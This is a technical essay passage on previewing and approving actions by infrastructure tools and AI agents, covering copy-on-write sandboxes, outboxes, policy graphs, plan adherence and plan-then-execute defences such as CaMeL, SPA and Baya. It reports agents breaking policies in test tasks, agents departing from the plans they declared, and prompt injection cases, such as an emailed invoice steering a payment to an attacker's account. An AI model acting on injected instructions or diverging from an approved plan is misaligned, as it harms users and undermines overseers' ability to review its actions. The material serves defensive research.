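A good preview does not require a restricted language like Terraform's. With Pulumi, engineers write their infrastructure in ordinary languages such as Python and TypeScript, using loops, functions and outside libraries, and `pulumi preview` still lists the resources to create, update and delete, much as Terraform does.

Pulumi gets the list of declared resources by running the program, much as engineers run CDK code to produce a template. During a preview, a line such as `Bucket("logs")` sends a declaration to Pulumi's engine without creating a storage bucket. The engine compares the declaration with its record of what exists. If the program loops over three names, the engine receives three declarations.

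The preview becomes less reliable when the program needs a value that doesn't exist yet. Take the earlier example of a database cluster that needs one DNS record per address. In Pulumi the request looks roughly like this:

```
cluster.addresses.apply(
    lambda found: [DnsRecord(address) for address in found])
```

The second line is a callback, a function that Pulumi calls once it has the addresses. During the first preview the cluster doesn't exist yet, so there are no addresses and Pulumi doesn't call the function. The preview lists the cluster but not the DNS records. When the engineer runs the update, Pulumi creates the cluster, calls the function and creates the records. Pulumi's documentation advises against creating resources inside callbacks because the preview may then be wrong.

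This is a monadic combination inside a tool that otherwise works by comparing declarations. Stable versions of Terraform refuse to plan the same request. Pulumi's behaviour is more convenient for the engineer, but Terraform's refusal is safer for an approver, because the approver knows that something is missing.

Pulumi's engine also tracks only declared resources. Pulumi runs the program during both the preview and the update, so a program that sends an email with ordinary Python code sends it twice.

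So the quality of a preview depends more on the model than on the language. A Python program that declares known resource types gets a good preview, while a shell script inside a Terraform configuration gets almost none. The language still affects how easily an engineer can act outside the model, since Terraform requires a special block that a reviewer can search for, while any line of Python in a Pulumi program might do it.

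### Does the order of changes matter?

Long before Terraform existed, Traugott and Brown argued in *Why Order Matters* (2002) that the cheapest way to keep two machines identical is to make the same changes on both in the same order. An administration tool runs on the machine it is changing, so each change can affect how later ones behave. For example, a new version of a system library might change how the next installer runs. Testing one order therefore tells an administrator little about the others, and ten changes can be made in 3,628,800 orders.

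Mark Burgess, who created the configuration tool CFEngine, took the opposite approach. He built it on convergent operations, which bring a machine to the right state from any starting point and then leave it alone. If *C* is the operation, *q* is any state and *q*\* is the desired state, then

> *C*(*q*) = *q*\* and *C*(*q*\*) = *q*\*

"Set this file's contents to the following text" is convergent, but "add a line to this file" isn't. If two convergent operations govern separate parts of a machine, they can run in either order. If one depends on the other, as when a settings file belongs in a directory that a package creates, the first attempt may fail, but a later run will succeed.

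Burgess's operations suit previews well, but they must not conflict. Two operations that set the same file to different texts will keep undoing each other, as the two RabbitMQ declarations did. Repeating an operation also can't restore data that a change has destroyed. Traugott and Brown's method works with steps that aren't convergent, but testing the sequence predicts the outcome only for machines that start in the same state.

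Ansible is partly declarative, because most of its modules are convergent, and partly imperative, because its tasks run in order. The dry run of the four-task playbook went wrong exactly where order mattered, at the restart that needed the installation and at the settings that depended on the version.

### Analysing scripts without running them

Researchers have also tried to learn what scripts do by examining their code. The tool *Rehearsal* (Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha, 2016) checks whether a Puppet configuration always has the same result. People who write these configurations declare which resources depend on which, and Puppet may apply the resources in any order that respects those dependencies. The tool translates the resources into file system operations and uses an automated solver to look for two permitted orders with different outcomes. It found such a conflict in six of 13 publicly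 available configurations. The sample is too small to give a general rate, but it shows that people sometimes leave out dependencies that matter when they write declarative configurations. The tool doesn't handle `exec` resources, because they can run any shell command.

Shell scripts are harder to analyse because a script can build the text of a command while it runs. *ABASH* (Mazurak and Zdancewic, 2007) tracks the possible values of a script's variables to find common mistakes. It found bugs in 20 of 49 scripts from popular internet repositories, but it may miss errors, and some of its warnings are false.

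The CoLiS project went further by analysing the scripts that Debian, a Linux distribution, runs when a user installs, upgrades or removes a package. These scripts have full control of the machine, so a mistake can do serious damage. Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues (2020), in *Analysing Installation Scenarios of Debian Packages*, counted 28,814 of them, nearly all in the standard shell language. Their tools use symbolic execution. They follow a script's possible paths with symbols in place of real files and work out how each path would change the file system. The researchers used the tools to report more than 150 violations of Debian's rules, over half of which Debian's developers had fixed by publication.

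Symbolic execution comes closer to a preview than any of the dry-run modes because it analyzes each step using the effects of the earlier ones. If the first command creates a directory, the analysis of the second command includes that directory. But the result covers many possible starting states, so an administrator who wants to know what will happen on a particular server still has to find out which execution path applies.

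Five years later, shell programmers still had little help of this kind in ordinary work. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, observe that even careful programmers discover devastating bugs only when a script runs, and they argue for analysing scripts beforehand. This is difficult largely because scripts do most of their work by calling other programs. The CoLiS researchers had to write descriptions of what commands such as `mkdir` and `rm` do to a file system. If a script calls a company's own deployment program, someone has to describe that program too before an analysis can predict its effects.

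## Can an imperative action be previewed by running it on a copy or predicting its result?

A preview tool that runs the script on a copy of the files doesn't need the CoLiS researchers' descriptions of commands. It then compares the copy with the original, shows the user the difference, and either keeps the changes or discards them.

This method also works for observation-dependent actions, such as those of the command-file script. On a copy, the script reads the real file and runs the real command, and the tool records what happens. The steps can be decided during the run, as long as they are settled before the changes reach the real files.

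### A clean-up script on a copy

Copying a whole disk for every preview would be slow, so these tools use copy-on-write, copying a file only when a program changes it. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, by Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, describes a Linux command called `try` that does this with a union file system, which presents several layers of directories as one. The real files are the bottom layer, and an empty directory goes on top. When a program reads a file, the system looks in the top layer first and then below it. When the program changes a file, the new version goes into the top layer. When it deletes a file, the system puts a marker there that hides the original.

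Suppose a directory holds two logs, a temporary file and a note of the last clean-up. A script called `tidy.sh` deletes temporary files, compresses one log and records the time:

```
rm *.tmp
gzip app.log
date > last-clean.txt
```

At 10:00 an engineer runs `try sh tidy.sh`. When the script finishes, the layers look like this:

| File | Real directory | Top layer | Combined view |
|---|---|---|---|
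| `a.tmp` | present | deletion marker | absent |
| `app.log` | present | deletion marker | absent |
| `app.log.gz` | absent | new file | present |
| `last-clean.txt` | yesterday's time | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| `error.log` | present | nothing | present |

To find the changes, `try` only has to go through the top layer. Its report looks roughly like this:

```
a.tmp (deleted)
app.log (deleted)
app.log.gz (added)
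last-clean.txt (modified)
Apply these changes? [y/i/N]
```

If the engineer types `y`, `try` moves the new and changed files into the real directory and deletes the originals that have markers. If the engineer declines, the real directory stays as it was. The `i` option lets them inspect the changes and choose which to apply. Applying only some of them can produce an inconsistent result, for example if they accept a new file but reject the new directory it belongs in.

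Lamprou and colleagues describe a mistake that this kind of report exposes. A language model wrote a one-line script to clean up its own directory, meaning the one where the script is stored. When a user calls the script from certain places, it fails to find that directory and deletes everything the user is allowed to delete. Few people would notice this by reading the line, but it is easy to notice in a report that starts with `/home (deleted)`.

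On a copy, a second command can also run on top of the first one's uncommitted changes, which Ansible's check mode does not allow. Installing nginx on the copy creates its files, and the next command finds them. Restarting nginx would still be a problem, because a copy of the files contains no running service.

### Committing the recorded files or running the script again

Suppose the engineer reads the report and approves it at 10:30. In the meantime, another program has created `b.tmp` and added 50 lines to `app.log`. The outcome now depends on whether the tool commits the files it recorded or runs the script again on the real directory:

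| | Commit the recorded files | Run the script again |
|---|---|---|
| `a.tmp` | deleted | deleted |
| `b.tmp` | kept | deleted |
| 50 new lines in `app.log` | lost | kept in `app.log.gz` |
| Time in `last-clean.txt` | 10:00 | 10:30 |

Committing makes the changes that the engineer approved, but it replaces the current `app.log` with a compressed version of the 10:00 one, so the new lines are lost. Running the script again keeps those lines but deletes a file that wasn't in the report.

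ShellVis, a tool for writing shell scripts, runs a script on a copy each time the user saves it and displays the effect of every line, but leaves the real run to the user. Horowitz and Heer (2026) demonstrate this in *ShellVis* with a script that sorts eight photos into folders by year. In the first version, the script moves each photo to a name such as `2022`, but the user has forgotten to create a folder with that name. The photo therefore becomes a file called `2022`, and the next photo from that year overwrites it. The user sees this in the display, adds a line that creates the folders, and then runs the finished script in an ordinary terminal.

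This second execution will almost certainly match the preview if nobody else is using the photos. An AI agent is less predictable, because a language model may choose different steps on a second run even when the files are the same. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran an ordinary coding agent three times on the same 100 programming tasks, and the number of tasks the agent solved varied by four. So once a person has approved an agent's work on a copy, the tool should commit that work rather than run the agent again.

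One way to protect the 50 new log lines is to stop everyone else from writing. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that makes the original read-only as soon as an agent makes copies of it. The agent can try several solutions in parallel, each on its own copy. The first to succeed commits its changes, and the system invalidates the rest because they started from files that are now out of date. This works for a folder of source code that only the agent is editing, but not for a busy web server's log directory, because the server can't stop writing while somebody reads a preview.

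### Checking whether a recorded result still holds

The alternative is to let others write and check for changes just before committing. TomasuLLM does this, although its purpose is speed and nobody reads its previews. A coding agent spends much of its time waiting for tests and builds. During these waits, TomasuLLM predicts the agent's next tool calls and runs them on copies. If the agent then makes one of those calls, the system must determine whether it can use the recorded result.

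It uses the result only if four checks succeed:

> reuse = same action ∧ current dependencies ∧ sound observation ∧ applicable effects

1. The recorded call must be the one that the agent now wants.
2. Every file that the call read must be unchanged, and every file that it looked for without success must still be missing.
3. The recorded output must be intact and in a standard form, without details such as durations and process numbers that differ between runs.
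4. The recorded changes must still be applicable and must lead to the recorded end state.

In one session, a syntax check read a copy of a source file, and the agent then edited the real file. The second check caught the mismatch between the two, so the system discarded the result and reran the syntax check. The second check would also catch the 50 new lines in `app.log`.

A shell command doesn't declare which files it will read, so TomasuLLM has to trace the file accesses of the command and any programs it starts. Yu and colleagues also assume that tools are deterministic, meaning that a tool's output and effects depend only on what it read. Under this assumption, if everything the tool read is unchanged, running it again will produce the same output and effects.

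`tidy.sh` breaks this assumption because it writes the time. TomasuLLM doesn't run a call ahead of time if the result can depend on a clock reading or random number that it can't capture. It also waits to run service restarts, final submissions, irreversible actions and calls to remote services whose state it can't track.

An approver needs less than this. They want the changes in the report, even if a fresh run would produce different ones, so a recorded time of 10:00 does no harm. They still need the second check, because without it the commit can destroy someone else's work.

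Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 of TomasuLLM's decisions and found no case in which it wrongly accepted a result, which puts the error rate below 0.075% with 95% confidence. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as an outdated file or a read that the tracing would miss, and the system caught or avoided all of them. On three sets of programming tasks, the agent progressed 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast with TomasuLLM as without it.

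### What the copies leave out

A preview on a copy is only as complete as the copy. All of these systems handle files well and much of the rest of the world badly or not at all:

| System | What it copies | What it leaves out | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `try` | files | effects over the network, other users, some devices | 1.0 to 8.3 times the normal running time |
| ShellVis | files that the script names by relative path | files named by absolute path, the network | 3.5 seconds instead of 0.5 for the photo script |
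| BranchFS, the working part of *Fork, Explore, Commit* | files in the agent's workspace | the network, messages between programs, devices | about 0.3 milliseconds to create a copy |
| TomasuLLM | files and some local data in a sandbox | remote services, which it doesn't call ahead of time | 0.08 to 5.5 seconds to create a copy |

Within those limits the previews are accurate. Lamprou and colleagues ran 25 test programs with and without `try`, compared the complete file systems afterwards, and found no differences once `try` had applied the changes. They also compared `try` with the built-in dry-run modes of five commands. `try` took 0.26 seconds on average and the dry runs took 0.03, because `try` does the real work, most of which a dry run skips. But `try` also found an effect that the copying program rsync leaves out of its own dry run when the user asks for a log file.

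Still, a program may behave differently under `try`. Linux treats it as the administrator of its own small environment, so it can write to files whose permissions would normally prevent this, but it can't switch to another user's account or send signals to programs outside that environment. A long list of changes can also overwhelm the reader. An optional module uses a language model to summarize the list, but the approver may then miss an important change if the model leaves it out.

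The gap in ShellVis is more dangerous because previewing a script can change the original files. The prototype runs on macOS, where Horowitz and Heer couldn't make the copy look like the whole disk, so a script that names its files by absolute path, starting from the top of the disk, reaches the originals. For example, previewing a script that deletes `/Users/anna/photos` would delete the real photos. Horowitz and Heer therefore consider the prototype unfit for general use. Their seven test users all found the sandboxing helpful, and several had been making their own dry runs by putting `echo` in front of destructive commands.

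BranchFS is fast enough for an agent to make a copy before every step. Wang and Zheng measured 292 microseconds to create a copy of a directory of 100 files and 310 for one of 10,000, because BranchFS doesn't duplicate any files when it creates the copy. The time to commit grows with the amount of changed data, from 0.3 milliseconds for a kilobyte to 2.1 for a megabyte. They have also designed a Linux system call that would isolate the running programs in each copy, but haven't built it.

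Running a script on a copy of the file system does not stop it from sending email. If `tidy.sh` ended by mailing a report to the team, running it under `try` would send the mail before the engineer approved the run. The engineer can have `try` block the network, but then the mail command fails and the preview shows a run that went wrong.

Horowitz and Heer explain that the method doesn't extend to the network because a tool can simulate how files behave but can't predict how an arbitrary remote computer will respond to a request. They suggest stopping at each request and showing it to the user, who can allow it, end the run, or type in the expected reply so that the preview can continue. They haven't tested this.

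### Holding back effects on the outside world

Some outside effects can be delayed until the task has been checked. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for AI agents that keeps changes to local files on a copy and puts emails, messages and other outgoing requests in an outbox. When the task is finished, the system checks the file changes and the outbox together. If they pass, it commits the file changes and sends what is in the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

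An agent investigating an outage might read logs that contain a secret key, summarize them, and prepare a message to the engineers on call. Each step looks reasonable by itself. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs, so it can stop the message if the recipients aren't allowed to see the key. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the key's exact text might miss it if the agent has reworded or encoded it.

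Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 tasks that lead an agent to break a policy. Without protection, the agent broke the policy in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 violations in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The perfect score is less impressive because the researchers built the tasks around the kinds of violation that Cordon looks for. On parts of two standard benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. When a user approved every risky action, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

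The outbox gives an approver a very good preview of a request. It contains the actual message and recipient, so there is nothing to predict. Cordon can't offer the same preview for tools that act through channels it doesn't observe, so it either blocks them or records that they crossed the boundary. It also can't take back a message it has sent. Undoing an action can at best repair the damage, and it doesn't let the approver see the result beforehand.

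Holding back a request fails when the agent needs the reply. Suppose an agent orders a server from a provider and must then enter the server's address in a configuration file. While the order sits in the outbox, there is no address. If the agent only has to copy the address, the system could put a placeholder in the file, much as Terraform does with unknown values. But if the agent asks two suppliers for prices and orders from the cheaper one, placeholders aren't enough, because it needs the actual prices to choose.

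The system then has to release the requests early or make up the replies. If it releases them, the approver gets a series of partial previews, as with Terraform's deferred actions, and some effects are already permanent when the later previews appear. That is acceptable for a price enquiry but much less so for ordering a server, where the first approval spends the money. If the system makes up the replies, the rest of the preview depends on a guess.

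### Trying the action on a model of an organization

An approver may care less about the reply than about whether an action breaks a rule. Sentinel, by Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, answers that question without running the action at all. It keeps a graph of an organization, in which the nodes are people, documents, projects and groups. Each node has attributes, such as who may read a document or whether a person still works there. Before an agent's email goes out, Sentinel translates it into changes to the graph and applies them to a copy:

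> *G*′ = apply(fork(*G*), *M*)

Here *G* is the current graph, *M* is the set of proposed changes, and *G*′ is the graph as it would be after the action. Sentinel then checks *G*′ against seven rules, called invariants.

For example, suppose a user asks an agent to read an overview written for partners and an internal financial report, then send a combined summary to Tom, who works at another company. Reading the documents is harmless, so Sentinel allows it but keeps a record of both. When the agent tries to send the summary, Sentinel adds two links to its copy of the graph, one from each document to Tom. The overview may go to partners, but the financial report is internal and Tom is external, so the second link breaks a rule and Sentinel blocks the email.

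A rule can hold, be violated, or be undetermined because the graph lacks a fact the rule needs. Sentinel allows the action if all the rules hold and blocks it if it violates a strict rule. If the action violates a softer rule, Sentinel asks for clarification. It also asks when a rule is undetermined, which is better than treating the missing fact as permission.

Wu and Gong tested Sentinel on records of five language models handling 120 office requests, half of them risky. The models saw none of the attributes that made an action forbidden and were told to be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions. They broke a policy in 286 of 300 attempts at the risky requests. Sentinel's decisions agreed with those of human reviewers 93% of the time, compared with 69% for a simple filter that checked only visible content. Sentinel stopped only five harmless actions but failed to block 37 of 304 violations.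 Those 37 include ten cases where it asked for clarification, which the researchers counted as a miss.

These results depend on a complete graph, which the researchers had because they invented the organization. In a separate simulation, the complete graph was enough to catch every violation. Removing a random tenth of its entries lowered the share caught to 87% on average, and removing half lowered it to 52%. Removing only the best-connected outside contact lowered the share by 23 percentage points. A real company would have to assemble the graph from its staff directory, document system and other records, and keep it up to date.

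Sentinel is closer to Terraform than to `try`, because somebody must decide which facts belong in the model and write a rule for translating each tool call into changes. For an email, the graph shows which information would reach Tom. It doesn't show what he would do with it or write back, so it can't supply the reply an agent needs for its next step.

### Forecasts by language models

A language model can use the session so far to guess a reply that no copy or graph contains, such as what a test will print, which page a click will open, or how a supplier will answer. Researchers call a model trained for this a world model. The agent could continue from the guess, and the approver would see a complete preview.

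TomasuLLM relies on such guesses to work several steps ahead, so Yu and colleagues measured how often they are right. They trained one model on records of coding sessions to predict the agent's next tool call, and its predictions were right 46% of the time. To predict what the call would return, they used a general world model with no extra training, and its predictions matched 65% of the actual results.

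Errors add up over a longer task. If each predicted result had an independent 65% chance of being right, the chance of getting five in a row would be

> 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.12

or 12%. Real errors are probably not independent, since some results are much easier to guess than others. In practice, 82% of TomasuLLM's chains of guesses produced at least one result that the system could use, but none produced more than four. Of the chains, 36% ended because the agent chose a different action, and 26% because a predicted result was wrong.

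These figures come from programming, where a model can often work out a result from code it has already seen. They don't measure how well a model would predict a customer's reply. Better models would presumably make fewer mistakes, and Yu and colleagues found that TomasuLLM's speed improved steadily as its predicted actions became more accurate.

However, even a very accurate forecast doesn't guarantee the result. Terraform requires its providers to return results that match the known values in a plan, but a supplier doesn't have to send the reply that a language model predicted. Terraform also marks values it can't yet determine as "known after apply". A predicted price has no such label, so the approver can't tell from the preview whether it is right.

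TomasuLLM never uses a predicted result as evidence that it can commit an action. The tool has to run on a copy, and the four checks apply to what the tool actually did. If the prediction is wrong, the system can still commit the action, and it discards only the later work that relied on the prediction.

An agent could use forecasts of outside replies in a similar way. Suppose the approver sees a preview in which a supplier offers a part for $40 and the agent orders it. They could approve the order only if the real price is $45 or less, and the agent would stop if the supplier asked for $60. This protects the approver from an overpriced order, but the agent still has to send the enquiry to learn the real price.

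## How much of an AI agent's task can be fixed before it observes anything?

An agent could write down beforehand what it will do for each possible reply from a supplier. The approver would then read a program with branches and wouldn't have to rely on a forecast of the reply.

Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, distinguish agents by the information from which they plan. Let *q* be the user's request, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on the agent's actions, and *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on their results. A step-by-step agent chooses action number *t* like this:

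> *a*ₜ ~ π(*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

The symbol π stands for the language model, and ~ means that the model may choose differently on another run. An agent that plans everything first chooses all *n* of its actions at once:

> (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) ~ π(*q*)

The second formula contains no results, so the whole plan exists before the first action runs. A fixed program is such a plan with branches added, so it is a selective combination rather than a monadic one. Ordinary software runs the program without calling the model to choose the next step.

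### Plans that nothing enforces

Many agents print a plan and then work step by step. The plan becomes part of the text the model reads, but each action still depends on the latest result. An approver who treats such a plan as a preview needs to know how closely agents follow it.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether language-model agents carry out the plans they declare, using DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. The tests covered 134 household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld), 1,341 tasks on websites (Mind2Web), 500 problems in real software projects (SWE-bench Verified) and 204 tasks on simulated websites (WebArena). In each run, the model declared a plan, and a step-by-step agent using the same model received the plan and the task. A run passed if a rule-based checker found all the plan's steps among the agent's actions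 in the declared order, with any number of other actions in between.

The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, from the lowest of the three models to the highest:

| Tasks | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 53–92 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 62–73 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 | 4–11 |
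| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 33–48 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 | 0–4 |
| WebArena | 42–68 | 66–85 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 | 5–33 |

The lowest overall figure is 12.1%, for Gemma on SWE-bench Verified. The range of 22–45% in the paper's abstract covers only the first three sets of tasks, so it excludes this figure. Plans of more than ten steps rarely survived anywhere, though some groups of these plans are very small.

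These percentages are rough because it is often unclear whether an agent has kept to its plan. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs by hand and agreed on 71 of them. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.35 with each other, and the checker scored 0.31 with one and 0.34 with the other. A departure from the plan can be sensible, for example if the agent finds the mug before it has searched every cupboard on its list, but it still differs from what the approver agreed to.

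An approver may learn little from a plan even if the agent follows it perfectly. One of the declared plans starts with "Look around and identify the location of a pillow", and the next step is to go there. The location is an unknown value described in plain English, so nobody can tell from the plan where the agent will go.

Oota and colleagues also built executors that enforce the declared order. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48% with an unenforced plan to 92% with the best of these executors. That executor isn't much use for previews because it tries up to four candidate plans, each from a freshly reset environment, and keeps the most promising run. Real environments can't be reset after an action such as a payment. The executor closest to a fixed program writes one ordered list and never revises it, and with it DeepSeek succeeded on 56% of the ALFWorld tasks. It was the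 best of the four enforced methods in only one of the twelve combinations of model and task set.

### CaMeL and the separation of planning from reading

The idea of fixing an agent's program before it reads anything comes from security research, particularly CaMeL, a system Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in 2025. They wanted to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. An agent that chooses its actions one at a time is especially exposed, because the model reads the attacker's text just before choosing the next action.

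Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA* that CaMeL uses two language models. One translates the user's request into code and never reads what the code's actions return. The other reads the emails and web pages but cannot change the code. An interpreter runs the code and, before each tool call, applies rules about where the data came from and who may receive it.

With this arrangement, a hidden instruction can still change a value but can't add a step. *Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a watch from a well-known brand. A dishonest seller may trick the agent into choosing a copy from another brand, but can't make it open the user's bank account and send money.

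The same separation also helps an approver. The planning model works from the request alone, so the program is complete before the run, and people or software can inspect it then. Piet and colleagues list this inspection among the method's advantages, although their main argument is security.

### The WebArena classification

Piet and colleagues went through 860 WebArena tasks to find out how many a programmer could write out beforehand. The tasks take place on simulated versions of a shop, the shop's management pages, a discussion forum, a site for software projects, a map and an encyclopedia. For each task, the annotators asked whether someone could write a program from the request and a description of the website's operations, without looking at the website's content. They sorted the tasks as follows:

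| What the task needs | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A static program | Put the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200 in the cart | 699 (81%) |
| A fixed program that uses a language model only to interpret data | Summarize the reviews of the best-rated headphones | 161 (19%) |
| New steps based on instructions found during the task | Read my emails and do everything they ask for | 0 |

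No agent carried out any of these tasks, so the figures are judgements about what is possible, not success rates. One annotator labelled each website's tasks, and all six annotators discussed the labels until they agreed. They assumed that every website has a complete and trustworthy programming interface. This is far from true even in WebArena, where the forum's interface has 16 operations and supports only a third of the forum's tasks. Piet and colleagues conclude that the missing interfaces are the main obstacle, since none of the tasks themselves require replanning.

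A task in the first two groups doesn't necessarily have an exact preview. One WebArena task is to delete negative reviews. A fixed program can fetch the reviews, use a language model to identify the negative ones, and delete them. An approver can tell from the program that it deletes only reviews, but not how many or which ones. The classification therefore measures how often the steps can be fixed beforehand, which is only one requirement for an exact preview.

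### Clicks and typed operations

Most web agents use a website as a person does, by clicking, typing and scrolling. These actions are hard to plan because their effects depend on the page. Piet and colleagues point out that clicking the same spot might bring up a product on one page, place an order on another and erase something on a third. The agent also can't see the buttons on the next page until it has left the current one. An approver who reads a plan such as "click at 400, 300, then at 620, 180" can see exactly where the agent will click but not what the clicks will do.

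An agent could instead plan to "click the Save button" and have a model find the button during the run. Foerster and colleagues built a desktop agent that works this way. Piet and colleagues note that misleading content on the screen can direct such a click to the wrong button even though the program hasn't changed.

Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, built a web agent that plans all its browser actions in advance, and knew of no established agent that strictly did so. If a page doesn't match the plan, the run fails or the agent has to make a whole new plan. In their comparison on WebArena, a step-by-step agent stayed closer to the routes people had taken and had an overall success rate of 38%. The planning agent did better on technical measures such as element accuracy, where it scored 89%.

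A *typed operation* solves the problem of page-dependent meaning by giving a whole task on the website a name, such as `search_products` or `add_to_cart`. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, require a contract with four parts for every operation:

1. The *signature* gives the types of the inputs and the result. For `search_products`, the input is a text and the result is a list of products, each with a name, a price, a rating and so on.
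2. The *preconditions* are what must hold before the call. A search needs a non-empty text, for example.
3. The *postconditions and side effects* are what the operation returns and what it changes. Each contract also classes its operation either as a read or as a change to the website.
4. The *error domain* lists the ways in which the call can fail.

The preconditions matter because websites often leave them out of their documentation. The simulated shop's documentation marks product options as optional when adding an item to the cart, but adding a shoe fails if no size is given. The program therefore has to look up the available sizes first. A step-by-step agent could learn this from the error message, but an agent that plans first needs it written down beforehand.

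A set of such contracts works much like a Terraform provider's schema. An approver can learn from the contracts what each operation changes, as long as their developers have described every effect that matters.

Girrens and Wang's experiments show that a planning model depends heavily on having descriptions of its tools. Their system, SPA, can hide these descriptions from the model because an attacker might have tampered with them. The model then makes up tools for the task, and the system looks for real ones that fit. About three-quarters of the attempts failed at this point, and the success rate fell from 53% to 14%.

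### Baya

Chow and colleagues built a web agent called Baya to test how well fixed programs work in practice. Several of the Berkeley researchers involved, including Chow and Piet, also worked on the WebArena classification, so they were testing their own prediction.

Baya gives the user's request to a coding agent that has no access to the website or the internet. The coding agent searches a catalogue of operations, reads the contracts of those it needs, and writes a Python program and tests that run the program against made-up replies. A separate engine then runs the program on the real website. If the program fails, Baya sends it back to the coding agent with the error message, and the agent may revise the program up to three times.

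An evaluation on 581 WebArena tasks compared Baya with two step-by-step agents, one limited to a browser and one that could also call the same operations as Baya. The evaluation used the models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 327 seconds | $0.70 |
| Step-by-step, browser and operations | 66.7% | 87 seconds | $0.34 |
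| Step-by-step, browser only | 55.1% | 60 seconds | $0.16 |

Baya's lead over the better step-by-step agent varied with the model, from 23 percentage points with Claude to 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the step-by-step agent did better than Baya on both shop websites. Chow and colleagues explain that some jobs are easier in a browser. To reorder an item, an agent in the browser clicks "Reorder", while a program has to find the old order, create a new cart, add the item, supply the addresses and submit the order.

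These agents differed in more than whether they fixed the program in advance. Baya's models ran inside full coding tools such as Claude Code, tested their programs, and used about twice as many tokens as the step-by-step agent that had the same operations. That agent called its model directly and could take at most 30 actions. Some of Baya's advantage may therefore come from the extra testing and computation. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can commit to a program before reading the website without losing accuracy on tasks like these.

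Baya also resisted all 84 prompt injection attacks. Planted instructions influenced the step-by-step agents in 16% of cases with the operations and 26% without, though the attacks seldom achieved everything the attacker wanted.

The table omits the main drawback, which is that Chow and colleagues built the interface for each website by hand. They inspected the websites' own interfaces, corrected the descriptions, and wrote browser scripts for everything that was missing, such as voting on the forum. Someone must also update these interfaces whenever a website changes. If an operation is missing, Baya can't work around this during a run.

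### What an approver could learn from one program

For the request about headphones, a program of the kind that Baya writes might look like this in simplified form:

```
found = search_products("noise cancelling headphones")
suitable = those in found with price < 200 and in stock
if suitable is empty:
    report "nothing suitable"
else:
    best = the one in suitable with the highest rating
    add_to_cart(best, quantity = 1)
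    report best.name, best.price
```

An approver who reads it before the run is in this position:

| | Known before the run | Known only during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | one search, and at most one addition to the cart | whether the shop accepts them |
| Branches | report that there is nothing, or add one item | which of the two the program takes |
| Values | search text, price limit, quantity | product, exact price, rating |

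The approver can also rule out some actions, because the program never places an order, deletes anything or sends a message. A step-by-step agent with the same operations could do any of these until it finishes.

The unknown product is like an unknown value in a Terraform plan, except that the program also contains the rule for choosing it. The rule is only as reliable as the shop's data, so a seller who buys fake ratings can still get the wrong headphones into the cart.

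A preview tool could fill in most of the right-hand column by doing the reads early. The contracts show that `search_products` changes nothing, so the tool could run the search, stop before `add_to_cart`, and show the approver the actual product and price. As with other early reads, the price might change before the approver answers.

Some programs have no unknown values. For example, one in Chow and colleagues' paper changes a forum user's biography to "Freelance Web Developer". The program contains both the username and the new text, makes a single request, and then reports success or failure, so it is about as exact as a preview of a change can be.

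Baya's Python programs are short here, but a long one may be hard to review. An earlier version produced structured plans, which listed the operations, their inputs and their order in a restricted format. Software can analyse such plans more easily than Python, and they could express filters, loops and conditions. With Claude, however, the average success rate across the four websites was 67% for structured plans and 82% for Python. The Python programs were better at jobs such as going through many pages of results or building complicated requests.

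### Fixed steps with values from outside

Every step of a program can be fixed in advance while its most important value is still unknown. For instance, if a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email, the steps are easy to set beforehand: read the invoice, extract the amount and the account number, and make the payment. But the agent gets the account number from the email, so whoever wrote the email determines which account is paid.

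For each request, SPA's planning model writes one plan from six kinds of step: fetch a stored result, call a tool, have an isolated language model extract data from a text, display something, choose between two branches, or repeat steps for every item in a list. SPA labels each value by how trusted its source is. A value that depends on several others gets the lowest of their labels, and an action inside a branch selected by an untrusted value is also labelled untrusted. Each tool has a minimum level of trust for its inputs. SPA checks the whole plan against these labels before it runs anything, and it rejects the invoice plan if the payment tool requires trusted inputs.

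Girrens and Wang tried SPA on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. The strict rules reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, and the share of plans that reached execution from about 81% to 37%. Under these rules, the check stopped 53% of plans, typically because a plan passed something from an untrusted source to a tool that required more trust.

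The benefit was small in this test. Of 949 attacks, four succeeded when SPA only fixed the plan, and none succeeded when the strict rules were added. Girrens and Wang warn that the attacks tested some dangers only weakly, especially those that arise when an agent stores data and uses it later.

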